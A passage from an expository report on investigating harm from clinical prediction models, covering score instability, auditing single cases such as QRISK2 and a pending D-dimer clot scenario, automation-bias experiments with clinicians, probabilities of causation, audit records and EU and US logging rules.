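A developer can estimate how unstable each patient's score is before releasing a model. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, recommend the bootstrap. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the training data, allowing repeats, then rebuilds the model and scores everyone again. The whole process is repeated at least 200 times. They tried this on models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. With 500 training patients, the rebuilt models could give someone whose original score was 0.2 a score between about 0 and 0.8. With 40,830 training patients, the range was 0.15 to 0.25.

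Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose two measures. The empirical prediction interval width is the width of the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of a patient's scores across repeated trainings. The empirical decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of trained models whose scores for the patient fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If 11 of 100 models score the patient on one side and 89 on the other, 979 (11 × 89) of the 4,950 possible pairs are split, so the flip rate is about 20 per cent.

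Miller and Blume also kept the training data fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the data. In a simulation with 500 training patients, this alone spread the scores of people at medium risk over about 14 percentage points in the largest network. New training samples spread them over 49 points. A logistic regression with a standard fitting method gave the same scores whatever the seed. In real heart-attack data, the widest swings were among high-risk patients, well above the threshold of 7 per cent, so many of these swings would not have changed a decision.

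Image models have the same problem. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 of them in sets of 50 that differed only in some of their starting weights. Disagreement within a set ranged from 1.2 per cent of images, for one type of model on blood cells, to 50 per cent, for another on breast ultrasounds. A hospital could run several models and send the case to a doctor whenever they disagree. This would not catch every error, because on some chest X-rays all the models made the same mistake.

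A high flip rate shows that a score was fragile, and an investigator could fairly ask why nobody told the clinician. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, want developers to publish the uncertainty of each estimate. They describe a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk were 0.05 or more. The model's formula gives 0.051, but the average over its plausible versions is 0.047, which is below his threshold. They would not discuss this uncertainty with every patient, since it can confuse or worry people. Fragility does not show that the score was wrong, because a different score from another plausible model is not necessarily the true one.

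### The modellers' reply

Modellers reply that a model can serve a population well even if individual scores are unstable. Barreñada and colleagues think a model's overall benefit to patients is enough to justify using it, even when an equally useful model would treat some of them differently.

An example from Stern shows why this is possible. Three of six patients will have an event. A method splits the six into a high-risk half with two of the events and a low-risk half with one. There are nine such splits, all equally accurate, and every patient is in the high-risk half in some and the low-risk half in others. The hospital misses one event whichever split it uses, but which patient's event it misses depends on the split. Höltgen makes a similar point about calibrated predictions, which give the number of events "without telling you which ones". When the stakes are the same for every patient,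 that number is enough to work out the total benefit of a policy.

The reply is a good one for a hospital deciding whether to buy a model. It also weakens an argument a family's lawyer might try, that another good model would have flagged this patient, because even if it had, it might well have missed someone else.

It is less convincing when a clinician is treating an individual patient. Lemeshow and colleagues concluded that intensive care scores should not decide an individual's care. Lockfisch and colleagues say that patients arguably have a right to consistent treatment, which a choice between equally good models can undermine. Barreñada and colleagues accept part of this, and say that a model should inform decisions without dictating them.

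### What a single case can show

Investigators can find five faults without determining the patient's true risk, by checking whether the right model received the right data and whether the clinician saw the result.

| Fault | What investigators compare | What a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|
| False input | The stored inputs with the laboratory's and clinic's own records | The model scored facts that were not this patient's |
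| Wrong version | The version that ran with the one the hospital had approved | The patient may have got a score the hospital never meant to use |
| Use outside the intended population | The patient with the developer's stated exclusions | Nobody had good grounds to rely on the score, which may still have been about right |
| Failed replay | The original score with a new one from the same version and inputs | The software or the stored records are faulty |
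| Display error | The score in the audit log with the figure on the screen | The clinician saw a wrong figure, even if the model's was right |

A false input can be clear, as it was in a British case involving QRISK2, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Many family doctors used QRISK2 through TPP's records system, SystmOne. In April 2016 TPP found that the built-in calculator was misreading codes in patients' records. The MHRA (2016), which regulates medical devices in the UK, confirmed that some scores had been too high and others too low.

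In *QRISK2 review process*, a letter from NHS England to doctors, Geddes explained that scores since 2009 might be inaccurate unless a clinician had cleared the calculator and typed in the data by hand. The formula was therefore sound, and if a patient's facts had not changed, a doctor could have exposed the error by typing them in. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* adds that the error had moved only a "handful" of patients across a treatment threshold, so a score can be provably wrong without affecting treatment.

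TPP recalculated the scores from each patient's latest data, so part of any change could come from age, new illness or treatment. For patients who had started statins, Geddes' letter advised doctors to say that nobody knew what their correct untreated score would be. A true replay needs the inputs as they stood on the day of the original calculation, and the hospital may not have kept them. The letter also lists people whom doctors should treat as high-risk without using QRISK2, such as those over 85 or with type 1 diabetes.

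Retraining a model is not a replay either. A new training run can give the patient a different score even when nothing was wrong with the old one, as Miller and Blume's experiments with random seeds show. Even a successful replay doesn't prove the score correct, because a false input will produce the same false score every time.

Checking one patient's score can also reveal a fault that staff have explained away in the group's results. In 2000 a hospital laboratory in Sheffield used software that combined a pregnant woman's blood results with her age, weight and stage of pregnancy to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. The millennium bug made the software miscalculate the women's ages. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* puts the number affected at 154. When the results looked odd, staff thought "it was a different mixture of women", according to The Independent's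 *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. The error lasted from January until a routine audit found it in May. Working out one affected woman's age by hand and comparing it with the software's figure would have exposed the error.

### The clot case with a pending D-dimer

Suppose the model ran before the laboratory finished the D-dimer test, and the software stored the pending result as negative. The laboratory later reported a positive. Correcting the entry and rerunning the model raises the score from 0.012 to about 0.16, as in the earlier calculation.

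That calculation used an invented coefficient, but it is close to the one implied by the raw counts in Yusufujiang and colleagues' data. By making the correction, investigators can show that this patient's score was wrong without knowing the patient's true risk.

The developer might object that no system could have used a result that did not yet exist. That is fair, but the model should then have treated the result as unknown. If *q* is the chance that a patient like this one tests positive, the score without the result is

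*q* × 0.16 + (1 − *q*) × 0.012.

This is above 0.02 whenever *q* is more than about 5 per cent. Nearly half of the patients in Yusufujiang and colleagues' data tested positive, so *q* would probably exceed 5 per cent even for a patient with few other signs of a clot. The clinician should therefore have seen either a score above the threshold or a warning that the result was missing. This is true even if the laboratory later reported a negative, although the correct score would then have returned to 0.012.

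Suppose instead that the D-dimer really was negative. The other inputs were also correct, the approved version ran, the patient was within the intended population, a replay gives 0.012 again, and the screen showed that figure. The clot in the lung then does not prove a fault in the score, because this patient may have been one of the 12 in 1,000.

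## Did the score change what the clinician did?

Suppose investigators have shown that a pending D-dimer, stored as negative, lowered the score in the clot case from 0.16 to 0.012. The error harmed the patient only if it affected what the clinician did. Investigators therefore have to judge the clinician's reliance on the score, meaning how much the decision depended on it. That depends on what the same clinician would have done for the same patient without the score, which investigators can't observe.

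### Why agreement does not show reliance

A clinician who had diagnosed a pulled muscle before seeing the score would have sent the patient home. A clinician who had planned to order an ultrasound but dropped the idea after seeing a score of 1.2 per cent would have done the same. The record would show a low score and no scan in both cases, although the score changed only the second clinician's decision.

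Interviewing the clinician may not show whether the score changed the decision. By then the clinician knows about the clot in the lung, which can distort their memory of how worrying the leg looked or how much the score mattered. People may also not notice what influenced them. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe a 2023 crossover study whose researchers linked nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance to its misleading effect. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that it had misled them. Research on trust in AI has a similar weakness. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 57 studies that measured trust, 41 of which relied mainly on self-reports.

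The medical notes may not show whether the score influenced the clinician either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped patients move from primary care to a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. That is a reasonable conclusion about the group, but a few doctors could have relied heavily on the chatbot without changing the overall pattern, and their notes would have looked like everyone else's.

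### Experiments with wrong advice

Experimenters can measure reliance because they decide who sees which advice. Most of their work concerns automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission, when a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission, when a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. In the clot case, the clinician may have seen 1.2 per cent and dropped a planned scan, which could be an error of commission, or may never have thought of a clot because no alert appeared, which would be an omission. Omissions are harder to investigate because there may have been no decision for the clinician to remember.

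*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in it had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of them, chosen at random, were offered error-free recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group's top diagnosis was correct 90.5 per cent of the time, and the second group's 76.1 per cent. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Some of the second group's wrong diagnoses may have come from physicians who never saw the flawed advice.

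A warning can reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations. Reliance on AI evidently depends on what else is on the screen, so an investigator needs to know exactly what the clinician saw.

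Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made a decision more like the one in the clot case, because they had to judge whether a tumour cell percentage was above or below 25. They gave an estimate, saw the AI's figure and could then revise their own. In 560 assessments with AI support, they moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments, replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

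A trial in lung pathology found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists made their diagnosis worse by adopting a wrong one from the AI in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2 per cent). The rate is low mainly because the model made only 120 errors, about one in ten of which misled a pathologist.

Two studies from 2023 found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

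*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 457 American hospital clinicians could judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. One of those models rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Adding heat maps, which showed that the model used irrelevant features such as low bone density, raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

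These rates are too far apart to give investigators a standard figure for the clot case, but they offer a clue about what to expect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. A clinician can look again at an X-ray, but the obvious way to check a score of 0.012 is to order the scan that such a low score is meant to avoid.

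### What a recorded first answer adds

The effect of advice is much clearer when clinicians give their own answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an answer and sources from CORA, an assistant based on a language model, and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts are enough to sort all 736 decisions.

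| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 44 |

Physicians gave 61 wrong final answers after wrong advice from CORA, but in 44 of these cases their first answer was already wrong. Only the other 17 were clear changes from right to wrong. CORA may still have contributed to some of the 44, since a physician might have reconsidered if CORA had disagreed. An investigator who had only CORA's answers and the final ones could not separate the two groups and might blame CORA for all 61 errors. Most of the 17 changes happened when physicians thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer. They gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

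Physicians made more of the errors by neglecting correct advice than through automation bias. In the 61 cases in the third row, CORA had the right answer but the physician's final answer was wrong. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial that found the same tendency. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a correct score would have led to a scan. A clinician convinced that the patient had a pulled muscle might have sent them home even if the score had been 0.16.

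Clinicians are more likely to ignore frequent alerts, a problem called alert fatigue. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, and responded less to computer prompts over a series of colonoscopies. If the clinician in the clot case had stopped reading the scores by the end of a long shift, the wrong score did not harm this patient. But the many earlier alerts might have, by leading the clinician to ignore the tool.

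In ordinary care, hospitals could ask clinicians for a first answer before showing them the AI's. The AI may still help at that stage, since *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial from the same year in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second one. The questions can be brief. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a simulation with chest X-rays, doctors said whether they saw a collapsed lung or wanted a CT scan to be sure, then saw the AI's annotation and picked one of four replies, such as "the AI made me drop the CT". A reply like that is still a self-report, but the doctor gives it before knowing how the patient fared.

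### The probability that advice was a necessary cause

Without a first answer, investigators can still ask how likely it is that the advice was a necessary cause of an error. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity, or PN. Let *x* mean that the clinician saw wrong advice and *x′* that the clinician did not, and let *y* mean an error and *y′* no error. Then

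PN = P(*y′*<sub>*x′*</sub> | *x*, *y*).

In words, among clinicians who saw wrong advice and made an error, PN is the share who would have made no error if they had not seen it. Error rates alone do not determine this share, because each decision happens only once, with the advice or without it. They do limit it, provided that the decisions made with wrong advice were otherwise comparable to those made without it, as random assignment would ensure on average. Tian and Pearl prove that

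max[0, P(*y*|*x*) − P(*y*|*x′*)] / P(*y*|*x*) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(*y*|*x*), P(*y′*|*x′*)] / P(*y*|*x*).

In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians were wrong 27.0 per cent of the time without AI and 38.3 per cent of the time with the biased models. Of the errors made with the biased models, the share that would not have happened without AI is at least (0.383 − 0.270) / 0.383, or about 30 per cent, and at most 0.383 / 0.383, or 100 per cent.

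The range is so wide because biased advice may prevent some errors as well as cause others. Out of 1,000 decisions, 383 are wrong with biased advice and 270 with no advice. If the same 270 errors happen either way, the advice caused the other 113, which is 30 per cent of the 383. But a model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80 will be right about the patients over 80 who have it, including some whom a clinician alone would have misdiagnosed. If the advice prevented 79 errors, it must have caused 192 new ones to reach the same total, and it was then a necessary cause of half the 383. At the extreme, it prevented all 270 and caused all 383, which is hard to believe but not ruled out by the error rates.

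If wrong advice never prevents an error, PN equals the lower bound exactly. That assumption may be roughly right when the advice is always wrong, but it is doubtful for a biased model that is sometimes correct. The 30 per cent bound is also uncertain. Jabbour and colleagues randomised clinicians to see explanations or not, but the 27.0 per cent baseline comes from two unaided cases that each clinician saw first, so the calculation assumes that those cases were as hard as the later ones. Even if the baseline is exact, the confidence interval for the 11.3-point fall puts the lower bound anywhere from about 21 to 36 per cent.

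We can't determine from the trial whether the advice caused a particular clinician's error. When an error is more than twice as common with the advice as without it, there is more than a 50 per cent chance that the advice caused any given instance, a threshold that matters to courts. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, errors were only 1.4 times as common with the advice.

The lower bound from the Pakistani trial is higher, at about 60 per cent. The top diagnosis was wrong 23.9 per cent of the time in the group offered flawed advice and 9.5 per cent of the time in the group offered error-free advice, which gives (23.9 − 9.5) / 23.9. The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because Jabbour and colleagues compared biased advice with no advice, whereas the Pakistani trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, which would have prevented some of the physicians' own errors.

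More detail about the patients can narrow the bounds. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a study in which researchers bounded a related quantity for 192 breast cancer patients, the probability that a treatment was both necessary and sufficient for the outcome. Calculating bounds within groups of similar patients and then averaging them lowered the upper bound from 23.7 to 16.8 per cent, while the lower bound stayed at zero. A hospital could group clinicians by experience or patients by symptoms, although small groups give imprecise error rates.

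### Harmful advice in the Kenyan clinics

Agreement is hard to separate from reliance in real care, as the Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier show. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined a tool in which clinicians clicked a button to have GPT-4o comment on their notes. Of the 115 encounters with harmful advice, reviewers thought the clinician had adopted it fully in 25 and partly in 42, so it reached the final notes in 67. In the other 48, the clinician did not act on it. Follow-up found no harm to the patients.

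In the study, clinicians followed 58 per cent of the harmful advice but only 22 per cent of the beneficial advice. Part of this gap may come from how the study counted responses. When the team audited the 37 most serious cases, most were omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who left such a note unchanged would count as having followed harmful advice, while one who left a note unchanged after good advice would count as having ignored it. Doing nothing would therefore raise the first percentage and lower the second.

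The 67 cases therefore show how often harmful advice and the final notes agreed. The advice probably changed the notes in fewer of them. Agweyu and colleagues say they cannot attribute any change to the tool with certainty, because a clinician may have already had something in mind but not yet typed it when asking for advice.

Their later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), avoided this problem by randomly assigning 103 clinicians to work with or without a newer version, which commented automatically. Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per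 cent higher. The trial was too small to detect rare serious harms.

Reviewers looked at 1,000 of the tool's most urgent alerts, called red alerts, and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases.

A tool with an average effect near zero could still have caused some treatment failures and prevented about as many others. For a patient whose treatment failed after a clinician used the tool, the probability of necessity is the chance that the treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had not used it. The adjusted result is consistent with any value from zero to 100 per cent.

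### Whether clinician oversight is a safeguard

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that a clinician review AI outputs to catch mistakes before anyone acts on them, an arrangement often called a "clinician in the loop". Strong and colleagues found 87 studies that compared people working with AI to people working alone, and 76 reported a benefit. Most measured short-term performance on a task, and few tracked patient outcomes.

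*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, May 2026) argues that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. It describes a hypothetical specialist who examines a thyroid lump and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means doing extra documentation, justifying the decision and reassuring the patient, and the specialist may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. Doctors already short of time and attention would also have to detect errors in systems whose workings they cannot see.

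The experiments support the critics on this point. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those 92 (52%) before they saw its answer and in 31 (34%) afterwards. Yet the same physicians did much better overall with CORA than without it. A tool can improve decisions on average even if its users are poor at catching its mistakes, so an overall improvement is weak evidence that oversight works.

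Stopping a third of the errors is better than stopping none, and clinicians often know things the model does not, which suggests where oversight is worth having. In the clot case, a clinician who remembered that the D-dimer was still pending could have caught the error at once if the screen had listed the inputs as well as the score. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work arguing that oversight also requires enough knowledge, mental space and authority to intervene. A clinician who has ten minutes per patient and must justify every scan below the threshold could not do much overseeing. Hospitals could test their own arrangements by planting wrong scores in simulated cases and counting how many the staff catch.

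### Evidence of reliance in the clot case

The order of events is the best evidence. If the clinician ordered an ultrasound and cancelled it a minute after the score appeared, with no new finding in between, the cancellation would be hard to explain without the score. A score produced after the clinician had written the discharge letter cannot have influenced the decision to send the patient home.

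Before the model could give a score, the clinician also had to enter whether another diagnosis was at least as likely as a clot. A "no" would mean that the clinician thought a clot was the most likely explanation but still sent the patient home after seeing 1.2 per cent, which strongly suggests reliance on the score. A "yes" would fit a clinician who already thought the patient had a pulled muscle, but the score could still have changed the decision, because many doctors would scan a leg if they thought a clot was merely possible.

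The clinician's past decisions can also help. Suppose that before the hospital had the model, this clinician scanned 70 of every 100 patients whose facts matched this patient's, and that since then the clinician has scanned only 5 of every 100. The share who went without a scan rose from 30 to 95 per cent. If nothing else changed, such as the guideline or the opening hours of the ultrasound room, the probability that the score was a necessary cause of the missing scan is at least (0.95 − 0.30) / 0.95, or 68 per cent, and at most 0.70 / 0.95, or 74 per cent. Group data can therefore give a fairly precise answer when the model has changed practice a great deal, but they cannot show whether this patient was one the clinician would have sent home anyway.

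Investigators also have to state what they are comparing the wrong score with. Suppose a clinician suspected a pulled muscle throughout but always follows the hospital's rule. Without the model, the clinician would still have sent the patient home without a scan, so the wrong score made no difference compared with having no score. But if the score had been the correct 0.16, the rule would have required an ultrasound and the clinician would have ordered one. The wrong score was therefore a necessary cause of the missed scan when compared with the correct score.

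## Do the records needed for a trace exist?

To compare the wrong score in the clot case with the correct one, investigators need to know what data the model received, which version ran and what the clinician saw. The hospital has to save most of this on the evening of the visit, because the patient's chart changes as new results arrive. Many hospitals keep only some of these records, spread across several places. The European rules that would require more do not apply to medical devices before August 2028.

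### A minimum record

The links from data to harm suggest that a hospital should keep seven items. The table shows these items for the version of the clot case in which the model ran before the laboratory finished the D-dimer test. The times, version numbers and uncertainty range are invented.

| Item | Question it helps to answer | Entry in the clot case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Did the model score this patient's real data? | 20:05: D-dimer "negative", laboratory status "pending"; the other five inputs match the chart |
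| Model and software version | What should investigators replay? | Model 3.1, records system 8.4 |
| Score and its uncertainty | Was the score fragile? | 0.012, range 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Threshold in force | What did the hospital's rule require? | 0.02 |
| What the screen showed, and when | Could the score have influenced the clinician? | 20:06: "1.2%, low risk", no warning about a missing result |
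| Clinician's response and reason | Did the score change the decision? | 20:14: "Agree. Probably a pulled muscle." |
| Action | Could different care have prevented the harm? | 20:20: sent home without an ultrasound |

The first row is enough to show that the score was wrong, but the chart alone is not. By the time doctors find the clot in the lung, the chart contains a positive D-dimer and perhaps a score of 0.012. Investigators who ran the model on the chart's current data would get about 0.16, so they would know that something had gone wrong. But they couldn't tell whether the input feed had sent a false value, the software had changed since the visit, or someone had mistyped another entry.

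Suppose the laboratory reported the positive result at 20:31, eleven minutes after the patient had left. Investigators would also want to know who opened the result and why nobody called the patient back. If a call that night would have led to an ultrasound, the missing call and the wrong score were each a necessary cause of the missed scan, because correcting either one would have led to the scan. A record that ends at discharge would omit the late result and how staff handled it, so the record should stay open until every pending result has arrived and someone has dealt with it.

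The clinician's reason is the hardest item to record accurately. A note saying "Probably a pulled muscle", typed eight minutes after the score appeared, does not show whether the clinician thought so before seeing the score. The experiments on reliance suggest that a first answer entered before the score appears would show much more.

Nobody could write a reason for every score from a model that rescores each patient every 15 minutes, so hospitals need a rule for when to ask for one. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) offers one, counting AI influence as material when a clinician uses the output as a reason to select, exclude or prioritise an option, or to decide how urgent the care is or what follow-up it needs. The score in the clot case would qualify because it was a reason to exclude an ultrasound.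 The framework is based on 21 sources that one researcher coded, and it still needs testing in clinics. It also depends on clinicians noticing what influenced them, which they often fail to do. It would be safer to ask for a reason whenever the hospital's own threshold governs the decision, whether or not the clinician felt influenced.

### What hospitals usually have

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented health system whose doctors use an AI assistant to draft visit notes. Its safety team notices that follow-up of abnormal test results is often late when doctors have used the assistant. To find out why, the team needs to know which version was running, which instructions and settings it used, and how often doctors accepted its text almost unchanged. Ojewale and colleagues say that in many real deployments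 these details are scattered across the vendor's documents, the settings of the records system, the developers' tracking tools and old emails. They do not count how many hospitals have this problem, but their account is consistent with Macrae's list of evidence, which hospitals and developers hold separately.

Records systems commonly keep an access log of who opened which part of a chart and when, mainly to protect patients' privacy. In the clot case, the log might show that at 20:06 the clinician opened the page containing the score, but it couldn't show that the clinician read it. If a nurse had read the score aloud from another screen, the log would name only the nurse. Many access logs would also omit the score itself. If the software recalculates the score each time someone opens the page, an investigator who looks a week later may see a different number from the one the clinician saw.

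The clinician's notes may not supply the missing information. In the chatbot trial and the Kenyan clinics, the notes did not reliably show whether the AI's advice had changed a decision.

Other organisations that use AI have similar problems. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof that a person oversees their AI system. They would need a named reviewer with the authority to act, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The guide also says that proof of log retention is often missing. A hospital with only an organisational chart could not show investigators who, if anyone, had checked the model's inputs.

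### Version changes

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis of FDA-approved radiology AI devices in which 44.9 per cent had received software updates. The figure does not show how often a device changed between a patient's scan and the investigation, which is what matters for a trace. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that the records of updates and of harmful events are not fully linked, so someone reading a report of harm may be unable to tell which version was running.

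Updates may well become more frequent in the United States. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before it significantly changes a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA can now approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, although the plan has to cover labelling or notification. This makes it easier to correct a model whose calibration has drifted, but an investigator can learn less from the device's name and original approval about which version ran on a particular day.

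An investigator can't replay a score from the version number alone. Someone, usually the developer, must have kept that version working, together with the software it depends on. The replay also needs the hospital's own settings. Each health system in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned Epic's second sepsis model to its own patients, so the supplier's standard copy could give a different score for the same inputs. Changes to the threshold need to be recorded with dates. If the committee in the clot case lowered it to 0.01 after the harm and the change was undated, a later investigator might assume that the new threshold already applied and that the clinician had broken the rule.

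### Why a language model may not repeat itself

A logistic regression always gives the same score for the same inputs, but a language model may not. One reason is that a language model builds its answer from small pieces of text, and the software is usually designed to pick each piece at random from the likely ones, favouring the likeliest. A single different word early in the answer can lead to a different diagnosis.

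An operator can turn this random choice off, but small differences may remain. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A busy server may group its calculations differently from a quiet one. If two words are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks.

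The developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the score was produced, or the hospital may have reworded the standing instructions it sends with every question. If the model looks up documents, it may now find different ones.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, give some idea of the effect. They had several AI systems work up the records of 546 emergency admissions five times each. Of the 15 patients with a clot in the lung, a system built on the language model GPT-OSS-120B correctly diagnosed 9 in its worst run and 12 in its best. At least three patients therefore got the right diagnosis in one run and a wrong one in another. Across all 546 admissions, each system's accuracy barely changed between runs, so a hospital that tracked only the average would have missed these differences. Each run was a complete work-up in which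 the system chose its own tests, so the results of replaying one question would probably vary less.

Investigators can still run the stored input 100 times to see how often the model gives the harmful answer. If it appears 60 times, the model was prone to it. If it never appears, either the answer was rare or it depended on an input or setting missing from the replay. Replaying the input can't show what the clinician read, so the hospital has to save that text.

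### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for systems it classes as high-risk, which include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and to monitoring the product after sale and its operation.

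The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not expressly require a diagnostic model to log the D-dimer entry, the score or the text on the screen. A developer could therefore argue that a log of crashes and error messages is enough, though that seems a poor reading of a rule meant to make a system's functioning traceable.

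Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the developer's duty to keep the system's logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the matching duty for organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. Both must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a third company supplies the records system and controls the log of what the screen showed, neither article clearly covers that company.

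None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. They will not apply to a model already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore use an unchanged 2027 model indefinitely without keeping these logs.

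Medical devices may be removed from the scheme altogether. The Council and the European Parliament rejected a proposal to remove them from the full scope of the AI Act in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But a separate reform of medical device law contains the same idea. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that devices would be exempt from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later adopted an act applying them. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned against this in September in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

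Developers who want to comply early have little official guidance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one published European standard for high-risk systems, which covers how a company manages quality.

American law puts more weight on what the clinician can see at the time. According to the Congressional Research Service, some decision-support software is exempt from FDA regulation if it meets certain conditions, including that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA has also somewhat loosened its guidance on such software. Being able to review the basis could have helped in the clot case, but an on-screen review leaves no evidence unless the hospital saves what was displayed.

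A 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, also required suppliers of certified records systems to let users see how developers built and tested a predictive tool. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping that requirement. The information describes the tool in general, so an investigator could not use it to find out what score a particular patient received.

### Six months of logs and three years to sue

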